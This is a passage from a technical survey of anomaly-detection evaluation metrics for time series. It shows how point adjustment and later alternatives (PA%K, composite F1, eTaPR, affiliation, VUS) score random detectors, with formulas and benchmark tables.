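| SWaT | 1,560 | 215 | 0.985 | 0.969 |
| SMAP | 821 | 121 | 0.976 | 0.961 |
| WADI | 713 | 44 | 0.947 | 0.965 |
| MSL | 215 | 25 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| SMD | 90 | 4 | 0.731 | 0.804 |

Using only two summary statistics of the labels, the formula comes within 0.02 of the measured value on four of the datasets. No feature of the signals, such as the number of sensors or the kind of attack, is needed to explain why noise scores so well.

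It also explains the SMD exception, which Kim and colleagues attribute to short segments. SMD's anomalous segments average only 90 steps, and its anomaly prevalence is the lowest of the five datasets. Random alarms have to cover about 2% of the series to hit most segments, and at that rate about a third of the alarms are still false after adjustment. Even so, the adjusted F1 of 0.804 is ten times the plain F1 of the same random scores, and a reader could easily mistake it for a good result.

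The remaining differences probably have two causes. On SWaT, the shorter segments are harder to hit than the mean length suggests, which lowers the measured score. On WADI and SMD, the measured scores are higher than predicted because the search picks the best threshold for each run, so lucky hits raise the score. This effect is larger when there are few segments. WADI has only 15, and the SMD figure is an average over 28 machines, each with only some of the segments.

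Luck in the threshold search has the largest effect when a series has just one anomalous segment, as in the UCR archive. The archive's median segment length is 101 steps and its median prevalence is 0.34%, so random alarms initially add only about one true positive for every three false alarms. The formula gives a series with these median values a PA-F1 of at most 0.29. But Lyu, who included PA-F1 as a control in a test of newer metrics, found a median of 0.65 for random noise across the archive's 250 series.

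More than half of the difference comes from searching for the best threshold. With one segment to find, the best threshold is just below the highest score in that segment. In some runs, that score happens to be among the highest in the whole series, so there are hardly any false alarms. If each run gets its own best threshold, the average for a typical UCR series rises to about 0.52. Lyu also recorded the highest score among 41 no-skill attempts on each series. The median of these was 0.98, compared with 1.00 for the best of six real detectors. So even when anomalies are rare and fairly short, a no-skill detector can score well if an evaluator may choose both the threshold and the run.

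### Why another replication found lower scores

Gim and Min repeated the random-score experiment on three of the datasets. Their PA-F1 on MSL was 0.907, close to the earlier result, but their values on SMAP (0.618) and SWaT (0.453) were much lower than the earlier ones. The detector was the same, since both experiments drew scores uniformly between 0 and 1 and averaged over five runs. The plain F1 values for random scores also match, which suggests that the labels were the same. The difference in PA-F1 therefore probably comes from the threshold.

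The formula can also be solved for the alarm rate that would produce a given score. If random alarms hit every segment, a PA-F1 of 0.453 on SWaT implies that the detector flagged about 33% of all steps, and 0.618 on SMAP implies about 18%. The rates that maximize PA-F1 are below 1% on both datasets. The low scores probably didn't come from alarms so rare that they missed most segments, because scores would then vary widely between runs, depending on which segments were hit. The standard deviation between runs was only about 0.0002 on SWaT and 0.0001 on SMAP, compared with 0.02 on MSL.

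Gim and Min state that they used the threshold with the best score, but other results in the same paper suggest that their search missed that threshold. On SWaT, USAD has a plain F1 of 0.739 and a PA-F1 of 0.548, although both come from the same anomaly scores. Point adjustment can't lower F1 at a given threshold, because it adds true positives and doesn't change the number of false alarms. The threshold that gave USAD a plain F1 of 0.739 would therefore have given it a PA-F1 of at least 0.739. Similarly, on one UCR series, a standard method called Isolation Forest has a plain F1 of 0.549 and a PA-F1 of 0.177.

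The threshold search for the adjusted score probably never tried the high thresholds at which alarms are sparse. The low values for SWaT and SMAP are therefore weak evidence that point adjustment is safer than the other experiments suggest. But they show that a poor threshold search can hide the inflation, and that a PA-F1 for random scores is hard to interpret unless its alarm rate is also reported.

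### Is one alert enough?

The argument for point adjustment is partly right. Once an operator is investigating an incident, further alerts about it may add little, so a metric that doesn't penalise detector C for the steps it misses in those events would be closer to what many operators want.

But this argument is about recall. It supports measuring event recall, the share of events that receive at least one alarm. A has an event recall of 0.87 and C has 0.80, and both figures fairly describe what the detectors do. If an operator cared only that every incident triggered some alarm, A would be a better choice than C, and B would be better still.

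A and B raise too many false alarms to be useful, and point adjustment hides this. A raises 200 alarms on average, of which 10 fall inside an anomaly, so an operator who responded to every alarm would find a real problem one time in 20. Yet A's adjusted precision is 0.70, which a reader would take to mean that 14 in 20 alarms are right. The protocol counts 434 true positives, most of them steps where A raised no alarm, against 190 false alarms. This inflates precision because a detected event counts once for every step it contains, while a false alarm counts as only one step.

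The reason given in *Detecting the Undetectable*, that one fault affects many consecutive steps, doesn't justify this either. It explains why an evaluator might treat those steps as a single event, but point adjustment counts them as hundreds of separate successes.

Combining event recall with ordinary precision, which counts only alarms the detector actually raised, keeps the practical argument without that side effect. In the running example, A and B then both score just under 0.1, and C scores 0.83. C still benefits from the rule that one alert per event is enough, since its plain F1 is only 0.375.

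Step-by-step precision can overstate how often false alarms interrupt operators, since a detector that wrongly flags 20 steps in a row may interrupt someone only once. But random alarms are scattered, and hardly any of A's 190 false alarms are next to each other, so merging neighbouring ones would still leave close to 190 interruptions.

The original argument also assumed that alerts would come early enough to be useful. When A hits one of its 100-step segments, the first alarm comes 34 steps in on average, which is over half an hour on data recorded once a minute. The adjusted score is the same as if the alarm had come immediately. Gim and Min show this with five made-up patterns of alarms around a single anomaly. Four of them get the same PA-F1 of 0.933, although their plain F1 ranges from 0.222 to 0.667. Two of those four differ in how early the first alarm comes.

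Some software does enforce a time limit. RealSeries, another Python library, lets the user set a maximum delay, and its tutorial uses 200 steps. For 500-step segments at 5% prevalence, requiring an alarm in the first 200 steps would lower the best average score for random alarms only from 0.92 to 0.85. An alarm within the limit would still earn credit for all 500 steps, so a random detector could recover most of the lost hits by roughly doubling its alarm rate.

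## Do stricter versions of point adjustment remove the inflation?

Point adjustment inflates the scores of random detectors because one lucky alarm makes a whole segment count as detected, while a false alarm counts as only one wrong step. Most proposed fixes make it harder for a segment to count as detected. Two others correct precision instead, and they work better against random detectors.

### Requiring a minimum share of the segment

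Kim and colleagues proposed a rule called PA%K, which marks a whole anomalous segment as detected only if the detector has flagged more than K% of its steps. Setting K to 0 gives ordinary point adjustment, and setting it to 100 gives plain F1. They meant PA%K to accompany existing metrics, and advised a larger K when the labels are reliable.

In the running example, detector C flags 30 of the 100 steps in each segment it finds. At K = 20%, all four segments pass and C scores 0.87, the same as under ordinary point adjustment. At K = 40%, none pass and C drops to its plain F1 of 0.375. Detector A flags 2% of steps, so no segment passes at either K and A scores 0.03.

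That looks like a cure, but A can lower its threshold. In a long segment, a random detector flags very nearly a share q of the steps. If q is slightly below K, hardly any segment passes. If q is slightly above K, nearly all of them do, and recall jumps to 1. The false alarms then make up a share (1 − γ)K of the series, so the score approaches

F1 ≈ 2γ / (2γ + (1 − γ)K)

with K as a fraction. At 5% prevalence and K = 20%, this is 0.345. Just below the cutoff the same detector scores 0.08, and an always-on alarm scores 0.095. Noise does a little worse on shorter segments, because the share it flags varies more from one segment to the next. With 100-step segments its best average is about 0.27.

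Gim and Min measured random scores under PA%K with K = 20%:

| Dataset | Always-on alarm | Limit from the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.190 | 0.54 | 0.475 |
| SMAP | 0.227 | 0.59 | 0.496 |
| SWaT | 0.216 | 0.58 | 0.453 |

All three measured values are at least twice the always-on score but below the limit. On MSL, the gap below the limit is probably due to short segments. On SWaT, it is due to the same poor threshold that lowered the PA-F1 for noise. That threshold flags about 33% of steps, so practically every segment meets the 20% requirement, and noise scores 0.453 with or without the requirement.

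Dense labels make matters worse. On PSM, the limit at K = 20% is 0.79.

### Averaging over K

To avoid having to pick K, Kim and colleagues suggest plotting the score against K and taking the area under the curve. On SWaT the area was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores. The limit formula predicts the second figure. Integrated over K from 0 to 1, it gives

area ≈ (2γ / (1 − γ)) × ln((1 + γ) / (2γ))

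which is 0.42 at SWaT's prevalence. The area separates this trained network from noise clearly, but noise still gets almost twice the always-on score of 0.216. On PSM the formula gives noise 0.64.

These areas allow a different threshold for each K. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (Pintilie, Manolache and Brad, 2023) instead fixes one threshold per detector. In one synthetic segment, a detector flags 2 of 11 steps and gets credit for all 11 at K = 0. Averaging over K lowers the detector's score on the test set containing that segment from 0.88 to 0.66.

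A fixed threshold reduces the inflation from noise but doesn't remove it. On WADI, random alarms on about 35% of steps would have an area of about 0.155. The six detectors that Pintilie and colleagues tested there score between 0.039 and 0.172, and only two beat 0.155. Anomaly Transformer, one of the other four, has an area of 0.109 on WADI and 0.220 on SWaT in every run, the same as an alarm that is always on.

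They also average the ROC area over K, so no threshold has to be chosen either. For random scores on long segments, the ROC area at a given K is 1 − K + K²/2, which averages to 0.67 rather than the 0.5 a reader would probably take as the chance level.

### Rewarding early alarms

PA%K can also underrate a real detector that raises the alert an operator would most want. Gim and Min compare a detector that raises a brief alarm as soon as an anomaly starts with one that reacts late but flags more steps. At K = 20%, the prompt detector scores 0.222 and the late one 0.933.

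A delay limit like the one in RealSeries avoids this, since any alarm in the first k steps is enough. Sørbø and Ruocco expect random guessing to do much worse under this rule, though how much worse depends on k. A random detector has k chances to hit each segment instead of L, so its score is the same as under ordinary point adjustment with segments of k steps. At 5% prevalence, its best average score is 0.37 for a limit of 10 steps and 0.77 for a limit of 100. A short limit is therefore fairly safe, but a detector that reacts one step too late gets no credit, even for the steps it did flag.

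A milder variant, also in their survey, fills in only the steps after the first alarm in each segment. This barely reduces the inflation when segments are long. With 500-step segments at 5% prevalence, a random detector loses credit for the steps before its first alarm, but its best average score is still about 0.81, compared with 0.92 under ordinary point adjustment.

Gim and Min replace the cutoff with a gradual decay. If the first alarm in a segment comes n steps after the start, the segment earns

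L × dⁿ true positives

where d is a decay rate between 0 and 1. They recommend 0.9 as a default. (Their definition of the decay function has the sign of the exponent reversed, which would make late alarms worth more, but their later derivations use the form above.) The prompt, brief alert now scores 0.933 and the late one 0.729.

For random alarms on long segments, the average credit per segment, and therefore recall, is

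R ≈ q / (1 − d(1 − q))

Precision is the decayed credit divided by the false alarms plus the full length of the detected segments. If random alarms hit every segment, this gives

F1 ≈ 2γR / (2γ + (1 − γ)q)

At 5% prevalence and d = 0.9, noise scores highest, at 0.27, with an alarm rate of about 11%. Longer segments don't raise this score, because a hit 200 steps into a segment gets almost no credit, whatever the segment's length. This is a real improvement on point adjustment, where the noise score approaches 1 as segments get longer. The 0.27 is still almost three times the score of an always-on alarm, although Gim and Min conclude that the overestimation disappears. On MSL, SMAP and SWaT, the formula gives noise scores of 0.39, 0.43 and 0.42, and Gim and Min measured 0.437, 0.454 and 0.412.

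The decay can also make random alarms score higher than a useful detector. Suppose C's alarms start 20 steps into each of the four segments it finds. C then gets credit for only 12% of each segment's length, and its score falls to 0.11. A's random alarms score 0.15 on average, because some land near the start of a segment.

The decay rate is per time step, so its effect depends on how often the sensors record. At d = 0.9, credit halves about every 6.6 steps. SWaT has one step per second, so an alarm 30 seconds into an attack earns 4% of the credit, even though attacks last 26 minutes on average. MSL has one step per minute in the version Garg and colleagues used, so a 30-second delay would span at most one step and reduce the credit by at most 10%.

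In Gim and Min's benchmark results, noise scores higher than all three trained detectors on SMAP and SWaT at d = 0.7. They attribute this to the detectors being slow. Some may be slow, but Anomaly Transformer scores 0.097 on SWaT, and a threshold low enough to flag every step would have given it 0.216. The search evidently missed the best threshold, so these results are weak evidence that the trained detectors are worse than noise.

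### Making false alarms as wide as true ones

Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) propose balanced point adjustment in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detector*. Their method fills in detected segments as usual but penalizes false alarms more heavily, widening each one to w steps that all count as false positives.

If w equals the segment length L, random alarms score on average at most 2γ/(1 + γ), the always-on score. A normal step counts as flagged if an alarm falls on any of about L steps around it, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)^L. A segment of L steps contains an alarm with the same probability, so the adjustment flags the same share of normal and anomalous steps, and precision is γ again. The adjusted score is in effect the plain F1 of a denser random detector. In the running example, A and B both score about 0.095.

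C's score depends on how its 20 false alarms are spread. If they are consecutive, they widen into one block of 119 false positives and C scores 0.79. If they are far apart, they become 2,000 false positives and C scores 0.28. The lower score is harsh but has some logic, since 20 scattered alarms would interrupt an operator 20 times.

The protection depends on choosing the right island width. With 500-step segments and 100-step islands at 5% prevalence, each hit again raises the score more than a false alarm lowers it, and noise can score about 0.25. No single width fits a dataset like SWaT, where one segment is far longer than the rest.

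Bhattacharya and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level for F1 and prove that noise stays below it if prevalence is at most one third. But their own formula gives a chance level of 2γ/(1 + γ) at prevalence γ, which is far below 0.5 on most benchmarks. At 5% prevalence, a detector that scores 0.3 would fail their test even though its score is about three times the chance level.

### Composite F1

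A simpler way to correct precision is to compute it before any adjustment. Garg and colleagues proposed the composite F1, which combines this precision with event recall. In the running example, C scored 0.83, and A and B scored just under 0.1.

They mix the two units because counting everything by event can also inflate scores. If an unbroken run of alarms counts as one prediction, an always-on alarm makes a single prediction that overlaps every event, so it has perfect precision and recall. Sørbø and Ruocco point out that the best-threshold version of this event-wise F1 is always 1 for any detector. Measuring precision by time step prevents this because every false step lowers it.

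Random alarms have a precision of γ at any alarm rate, and event recall can't exceed 1, so the highest average score they can reach at a fixed threshold is again 2γ/(1 + γ). Garg and colleagues' measurements show that searching for the best threshold raises this somewhat. Their best trained detector was a set of small autoencoders, one for each sensor. SKAB, a dataset from a water circulation rig, is 36.7% anomalous.

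| Dataset | Events per series | Plain F1, random scores | Composite F1, random scores | Composite F1, best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 35 | 0.089 | 0.122 | 0.695 |
| WADI | 14 | 0.109 | 0.132 | 0.530 |
| SMD | 11.7 | 0.082 | 0.107 | 0.833 |
| SMAP | 1.3 | 0.206 | 0.290 | 0.809 |
| MSL | 1.3 | 0.212 | 0.324 | 0.713 |
| SKAB | 34 | 0.537 | 0.544 | 0.561 |

The gain over plain F1 is largest on SMAP and MSL, where most series contain a single event. A random detector reaches full recall on such a series with its first alarm inside the event. If that alarm has the third-highest score in the series, precision is 1/3 and composite F1 is 0.5. When 5% of steps are anomalous, a random detector averages at least 0.23 on a single-event series, compared with a floor of 0.095. It also has a 5% chance of a perfect score, because that is the chance that its highest-scoring step is anomalous.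 Composite F1 is therefore much more trustworthy on series with many events.

Composite F1 can be far below point-adjusted F1 for real detectors. *Entropy Causal Graphs for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Febrinanto, Moore et al., 2023) compares 13 detectors on six datasets under plain, composite and point-adjusted F1. On PSM, the graph-based detector GTA has a point-adjusted F1 of 0.981 but a composite F1 of 0.433, about the same as the 0.435 that an always-on alarm would get.

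Composite F1 can also be lower than plain F1, because it gives every event equal weight. On SWaT, OmniAnomaly has a plain F1 of 0.78 and a composite F1 of 0.26 in the same comparison. If its precision was close to 1, that composite F1 means it found about 5 of the 35 attacks. These presumably included the attack that accounts for two-thirds of the anomalous steps, which would explain the high plain F1.

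Composite F1 penalizes brief alerts when there are false alarms. If C flagged one step in each of its four segments instead of 30, it would alert the operator to the same events with the same 20 false alarms, but its precision would drop from 0.86 to 0.17 and its composite F1 from 0.83 to 0.28. Without false alarms, the length of an alert has no effect on the score. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives an example in which flagging three steps of a seven-step event scores 1, and so does flagging five. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user needs to know how long an anomaly lasted.

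### Requiring overlap in both directions

Hwang, Yun and colleagues doubt that one alarm is always enough to count an event as detected, so their time-series aware precision and recall (TaPR, 2019) requires the alarms to cover a minimum share of the event. By default, half of the credit is for detecting the event, and the other half depends on how much of it the alarms cover.

*OIPR* (2025) gives an example in which this kind of event counting rewards mistakes. Errors at two time steps raise precision from 0.5 to 0.75 and F1 from 0.40 to 0.43, apparently because they split one correct run of alarms into three, and each counts as a separate success.

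Hwang has acknowledged that TaPR sometimes overrates detectors. The successor, eTaPR (2022), has two requirements. By default, correct runs of alarms must cover at least 10% of an event, and at least half of a run must lie inside detected events. The documentation of faster-etapr, a Python implementation, gives the formulas. A detected event with a covered share p earns

(1 + p) / 2

and an undetected one earns 0. Recall is the average over all events. Precision scores each run of alarms in the same way, with p as the share of the run that lies inside events, and weights it by the square root of its length.

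In the running example, an always-on alarm scores 0 because it produces a single run, only 5% of which is anomalous. Detector A also scores 0 almost always, because it would need ten hits in a 100-step segment and averages two. A random detector with a higher alarm rate can meet the 10% requirement, but the share of its runs inside events is still about γ, so its score is at most roughly 2γ/(1 + γ). Detector C scores 0.64 if its false alarms form one run and each detected segment contains one run of 30.

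Breaking up alarms can still help a skilled detector. If C's false alarms are scattered and each segment contains one run of 30 alarms, its precision is 0.52. Scattering those 30 alarms within the segment raises precision to 0.86, because 30 separate alarms have more total weight than one run of 30. Random detectors can't benefit from this, since their false alarms are just as scattered as their hits.

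The overlap requirement is hard to meet on long events. A detector would have to flag 3,590 steps, or about an hour of alarms, to get any credit for SWaT's longest attack.

### One prompt alert against random alarms

If one alert per event is enough, the ideal detector raises an alarm only on the first step of each event. The table compares this detector's score with the best average score that random alarms can reach at a fixed threshold. Both columns assume the running example's five 100-step segments and 5% prevalence.

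| Scoring rule | One prompt alert per event | Best average for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Point adjustment | 1 | 0.77 |
| PA%K, K = 20% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Delay limit of 10 steps | 1 | 0.37 |
| Decay, d = 0.9 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Balanced adjustment, 100-step islands | 1 | 0.095 |
| Composite F1 | 1 | 0.095 |
| eTaPR, default settings | 0 | about 0.09 |

Only balanced adjustment and composite F1 give the prompt detector a perfect score without letting noise beat an always-on alarm. PA%K ranks noise above the ideal detector. eTaPR keeps the score for noise low, but it does so by not counting a single alert as enough. Composite F1 is easier to use than balanced adjustment because it has no width to choose and works with segments of any length.

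It is still in use. *FourStat* (2026) reports it together with an event-based ranking measure, which counts an event as correctly ranked if at least one of its steps scores higher than every normal step. This measure also needs only one good alert per event, but a random detector would rank each event in the running example correctly only about 1% of the time. However, a single extreme false alarm can make every event count as missed.

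## Do range-based, distance-based and buffered measures reward noise?

Other measures score runs of alarms, distances in time, or labels with soft edges instead of building on point adjustment. Detector A, which flags a random 2% of steps in the running example, scores from 0.03 to 0.66 under these measures.

### Scoring runs of alarms

Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, score whole events and whole runs of alarms instead of single steps. Each event gets a recall of

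α × existence + (1 − α) × fragmentation × overlap

Existence is 1 if at least one alarm falls in the event and 0 otherwise. Overlap is the share of the event that the alarms cover, and the evaluator can give more weight to the event's early, middle or late steps. The fragmentation factor is 1 if a single run of alarms covers the event. If x runs cover it, the evaluator can lower the factor, for example to 1/x. The weight α sets how much existence counts, and its default is 0. Recall is the average over events.

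For precision, each run of alarms is scored by the share of its steps that lie inside events, with the same optional fragmentation factor. Precision is the average of these scores and has no existence term.

Tatbul and colleagues don't give a chance level, but it can be derived from their definitions. With the default settings, random alarms cover a share q of each event, so recall is q. A run of random alarms lands in an event with probability about γ, so precision is about γ. F1 is then 2γq/(γ + q), the same as plain F1. Weighting early or late steps doesn't change this, because random alarms fall evenly across an event. A fragmentation penalty can only lower the score.

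Raising α moves recall towards event recall, which is easy to increase with scattered alarms. The table shows the effect in the running example. C's figures hold if its alarms form one run in each segment it detects and its 20 false alarms form another run.

| Existence weight α | Recall of A | F1 of A (random 2%) | F1 of B (always on) | F1 of C (finds four segments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.095 | 0.37 |
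| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.80 |

At α = 1, recall equals event recall, and A beats C on it. A's F1 stays low because its precision is still about 0.05. Random alarms at a fixed threshold can't average an F1 above about 2γ/(1 + γ), whatever the value of α.

### What averaging over runs can hide

Range-based precision gives every run of alarms the same weight. If C's 20 false alarms form one run, four of its five runs are correct and its precision is 0.80. If they are scattered, only four of 24 runs are correct and its precision is 0.17. A false alarm that lasts for thousands of steps lowers precision no more than one that lasts a single step.

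In *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022) built an adversary that exploits this. It requires the location of one event. Inside that event, it flags every other step, which produces many short, perfectly precise runs. Outside the event, it flags every step.

In the running example, the adversary flags every other step of one 100-step event, which creates about 50 correct runs. It also flags all the other 9,900 steps, but these form only two runs, one on each side of the event. Range-based precision is therefore about 0.96, although 95% of the flagged steps are normal. The adversary covers four events completely and half of the fifth, so recall is 0.9 and range-based F1 is about 0.93. Its plain F1 is 0.086, lower than that of an always-on alarm.

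Huet and colleagues tested it on four real datasets against three published detectors each. The first three datasets come from the Numenta benchmark.

| Dataset | Events | Range-based F1, best published detector | Range-based F1, adversary | Plain F1, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine temperature | 2 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| New York taxi passengers | 3 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Tweets about Apple | 2 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
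| SWaT | 35 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.21 |

The adversary needs very little skill, though it isn't strictly a no-skill detector. On the taxi data, it can find its one event by looking for fewer than 1,250 passengers. A blind detector could also find an event by guessing. If it flags alternate steps in a random 50-step stretch of the running example and every step elsewhere, the stretch lies wholly inside an event in about one run in 40. That run would score about 0.94, so the trick would benefit anyone who reports the best of many runs.

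A fragmentation penalty of 1/x only lowers the adversary's F1 to about 0.87. It removes nearly all the recall for the event the adversary splits up, but the other four events keep full recall and the short runs keep full precision. TaPR, the overlap-based measure from 2019, has the same weakness and gives the adversary a score between 0.96 and 1.00. Its successor, eTaPR, is much more resistant because it gives long runs more weight and gives no credit for runs that lie mostly outside events. By its formulas, the adversary would score about 0.19 in the running example.

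Composite F1 has a related weakness, which Huet and colleagues mention in a footnote. Its precision counts time steps, so a detector that flags all of one known event gets many true positives, which offset blind alarms elsewhere. In the running example, a detector that flags one whole segment and then one step in every 100 across the rest of the series hits all five events, with a precision of 0.52 and a composite F1 of 0.69.

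This works better when the known event is longer. On SWaT, a detector that flagged the 35,900-step attack and every 100th step elsewhere would have a precision of about 0.90. If every attack lasts at least 100 steps, its composite F1 would be about 0.95, even though it has real information about only one of the 35 attacks. Composite F1 is therefore safe against pure noise, but less safe against noise combined with one easy detection.

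### Measuring the distance to the nearest event

Huet and colleagues proposed the affiliation measures to prevent such local tricks from affecting the whole score. They also wanted to give credit to an alarm that narrowly misses an event. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the series into zones, one per event, by assigning each time step to its nearest event.
2. For precision, measure the distance from each alarm to the event in its zone. For recall, measure the distance from each step of the event to the nearest alarm in the zone.
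3. Convert each distance into the probability that a single random point in the zone would be at least as far away. Average these probabilities within each zone, then across zones.

An alarm inside an event scores 1 for precision, and an alarm at the far edge of the zone scores close to 0. The adversary gains nothing from splitting up its alarms, because they affect only one zone.

The third step fixes the chance level of precision. Compared with other random points, random alarms do better half the time and worse half the time, so they average about 0.5. The exact value is slightly higher because every alarm inside the event gets a full 1. If the event fills a share p of its zone, the precision of random alarms is

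1/2 + p²/2

Recall depends on the number of alarms. Huet and colleagues show that a single random alarm in a zone has an expected recall of 0.5. With k random alarms, only the nearest one counts. Its score is the highest of k numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which averages k/(k + 1). The more random alarms a detector raises, the closer its recall gets to 1, and its precision doesn't fall. The running example has zones of about 2,000 steps, which gives:

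| Random alarms per zone | Precision | Recall | Affiliation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 40 (detector A) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| every step (detector B) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Huet and colleagues argue that the measures are robust because a precision of about 0.5 shows that the alarms carry no information about the event. This is true of precision, but they also give 0.5 as the random level for recall, which is correct only for a detector with one alarm per zone. When precision and recall are combined into F1, noise scores 0.67, which many readers would consider a decent result.

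This is easy to miss in their own benchmark. On the machine temperature data, a neural-network detector called LSTM-AD has an affiliation F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, the same as an always-on alarm. Its plain F1 of 0.12 is also close to that of an always-on alarm. On the taxi data, the adversary has an affiliation F1 of 0.70, while the best of the three published detectors has 0.67.

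Random alarms can also raise the score of a detector with real skill. Suppose C raises no false alarms, and its alarms sit in the middle of the four segments it finds. Its precision is 1, because the average leaves out zones that contain no alarms. Its recall is 0.79, because the missed event counts as 0, and its F1 is 0.88. If C adds four random alarms in the zone of the missed event, recall there rises from 0 to about 0.8. Precision drops to 0.90, but F1 rises to 0.92. Giving empty zones a precision of 0.5 instead of leaving them out would not fix this, because the four random alarms would then not lower C's precision at all.

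### Rescaling affiliation precision

*SimAD* criticises affiliation F1 for separating detectors too weakly and proposes two corrected versions. The first, unbiased affiliation (UAff), rescales precision so that noise gets 0:

(precision − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the affiliation precision of random scores on the same dataset. UAff-F1 combines this with the original recall and is negative if precision is below r. The second version, normalised affiliation (NAff), sets r to 0.5 on every dataset, which avoids measuring it. NAff works well where events are small compared with their zones, but less well elsewhere, as the results for random scores show.

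| Dataset | Precision predicted from prevalence | Measured precision | Affiliation F1 | NAff-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.506 | 0.513 | 0.678 | 0.052 |
| SMAP | 0.508 | 0.515 | 0.680 | 0.057 |
| SWaT | 0.507 | 0.529 | 0.692 | 0.111 |
| WADI | 0.502 | 0.548 | 0.708 | 0.175 |
| PSM | 0.539 | 0.532 | 0.694 | 0.119 |
| Swan | 0.553 | 0.548 | 0.700 | 0.176 |

The second column uses the formula for random precision with the dataset's prevalence in place of p, as *SimAD* suggests when nobody has measured r. This would be accurate if every event filled the same share of its zone. WADI is the clearest exception. Only about 6% of its steps are anomalous, but its measured precision of 0.548 means that p² averages 0.096. Some of its events must fill a large part of their zones, probably because they are close to neighbouring events. Using the predicted value for WADI would therefore leave random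 scores with a UAff-F1 of about 0.17.

The rescaling changes the published comparison. Averaged over the six datasets, random scores have an affiliation F1 of 0.69, close to the SimAD detector's 0.75, but the NAff-F1 is 0.12 for random scores and 0.47 for SimAD. On SMAP, the neural network USAD has an affiliation F1 of 0.50 but a UAff-F1 of −0.32, because its alarms are farther from the events than random ones would be.

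NAff also removes most of the incentive to add noise. When C adds its four random alarms, its NAff-F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.87. But the correction applies only to precision. A detector that raises alarms throughout the series still has a recall close to 1, so it gets a positive score if its precision is even slightly above chance. With a precision of 0.55 and full recall, NAff-F1 is 0.18.

### Widening the labels

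A third group of measures deals with vague event boundaries by softening the labels. Paparrizos, Boniol and colleagues (2022), in *Volume Under the Surface*, add a buffer on each side of every event. Steps inside the event keep a label of 1. A step at distance d outside it gets

√(1 − d/(2b))

where b is the length of the buffer on one side. The label falls from 1 at the edge of the event to 0.71 at the end of the buffer, then drops straight to 0. An alarm on a step with a label of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a true positive and 0.2 of a false positive.

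Range-AUC is the area under the ROC or precision-recall curve computed from these soft counts. Recall is multiplied by the share of events that get at least one alarm, so a detector can't reach full recall by covering only a few long events. By default, the buffer on each side is half the period of the signal, such as half a heartbeat in a heart recording.

The result depends on the buffer length, so Paparrizos and colleagues repeat the calculation for every length from 0 to a maximum. The curves for the different lengths form a surface. The final score is the volume under the surface (VUS) divided by the range of buffer lengths, which is in effect the average Range-AUC over those lengths. VUS-PR uses precision-recall curves and VUS-ROC uses ROC curves.

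Buffers raise the chance level because random alarms now have more places to land and earn credit. The precision of random alarms equals the average soft label over the whole series. A full-length buffer has an average label of 0.86, so two buffers of b steps add about 1.72b to each event's credit. If events are L steps long and far apart, the chance level of Range-AUC for precision-recall curves is about

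γ × (1 + 1.72b/L)

VUS-PR averages over all buffers from 0 up to the maximum, so its chance level rises half as fast, by 0.86b/L. At 5% prevalence, this gives:

| Segment length | VUS-PR of noise, no buffer | Maximum buffer 20 steps | Maximum buffer 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Under VUS-PR, unlike under point adjustment, noise gains most from short segments, because the buffers can be many times longer than the events.

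On the 870 univariate series of TSB-AD, uniform random scores had an average VUS-PR of 0.03 with no buffer and 0.16 with a maximum buffer of 128 steps (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*).

That increase is much larger than the benchmark's averages would suggest, since the formula gives only about 0.04 for a prevalence of 2.4% and a mean segment length of 180 steps. Series with very short anomalies probably account for most of the difference. In the Yahoo collection of web traffic, for instance, the average series has about 1,560 steps and about six anomalies, each about two steps long. With 128-step buffers on both sides of every anomaly, detections in most of such a series would receive credit, and noise would get a VUS-PR of 0.3 to 0.4.

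A chance level of 0.16 is still too low to be mistaken for a good score, but the chance level varies between series. A VUS-PR of 0.35 could be noise on a Yahoo series and strong evidence of skill on a series with 500-step events. Averages over a mixed benchmark hide this difference.

VUS-ROC has a chance level of 0.5 without buffers, and buffers raise it. Paparrizos and colleagues calculate recall as the credit earned divided by the average of the original and soft label totals. That average is smaller than the total credit available, so a random detector reaches full recall before it flags every step. With 100-step buffers in the running example, random scores would have a ROC area of about 0.65, assuming the software caps recall at 1.

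Long buffers also change which real detectors rank highest. Sylligardos and colleagues compared detectors with sharp responses, which need no buffer on most anomalies, with detectors that have broad responses. As the maximum buffer grew from 2 to 128 steps, the average rank of the sharp detectors worsened from 3.0 to 11.6, while that of the broad detectors improved from 12.5 to 4.0. A fine-tuned version of the pretrained model MOMENT rose from 13th place to first.

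### Choosing the buffer against a random baseline

AutoVUS, from the same paper, chooses a separate buffer for each anomaly and each detector. For each possible length, it compares two gains over having no buffer. One is the increase in the detector's precision-recall area around that anomaly, and the other is the increase a random detector would get, which equals the rise in the average soft label. AutoVUS picks the buffer that maximises

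(1 + detector's gain) / (1 + random gain)

and takes the shortest one if there is a tie. If no buffer helps the detector more than it would help noise, the anomaly gets no buffer. The final score is also rescaled so that noise has an expected value of 0 for any fixed set of buffers.

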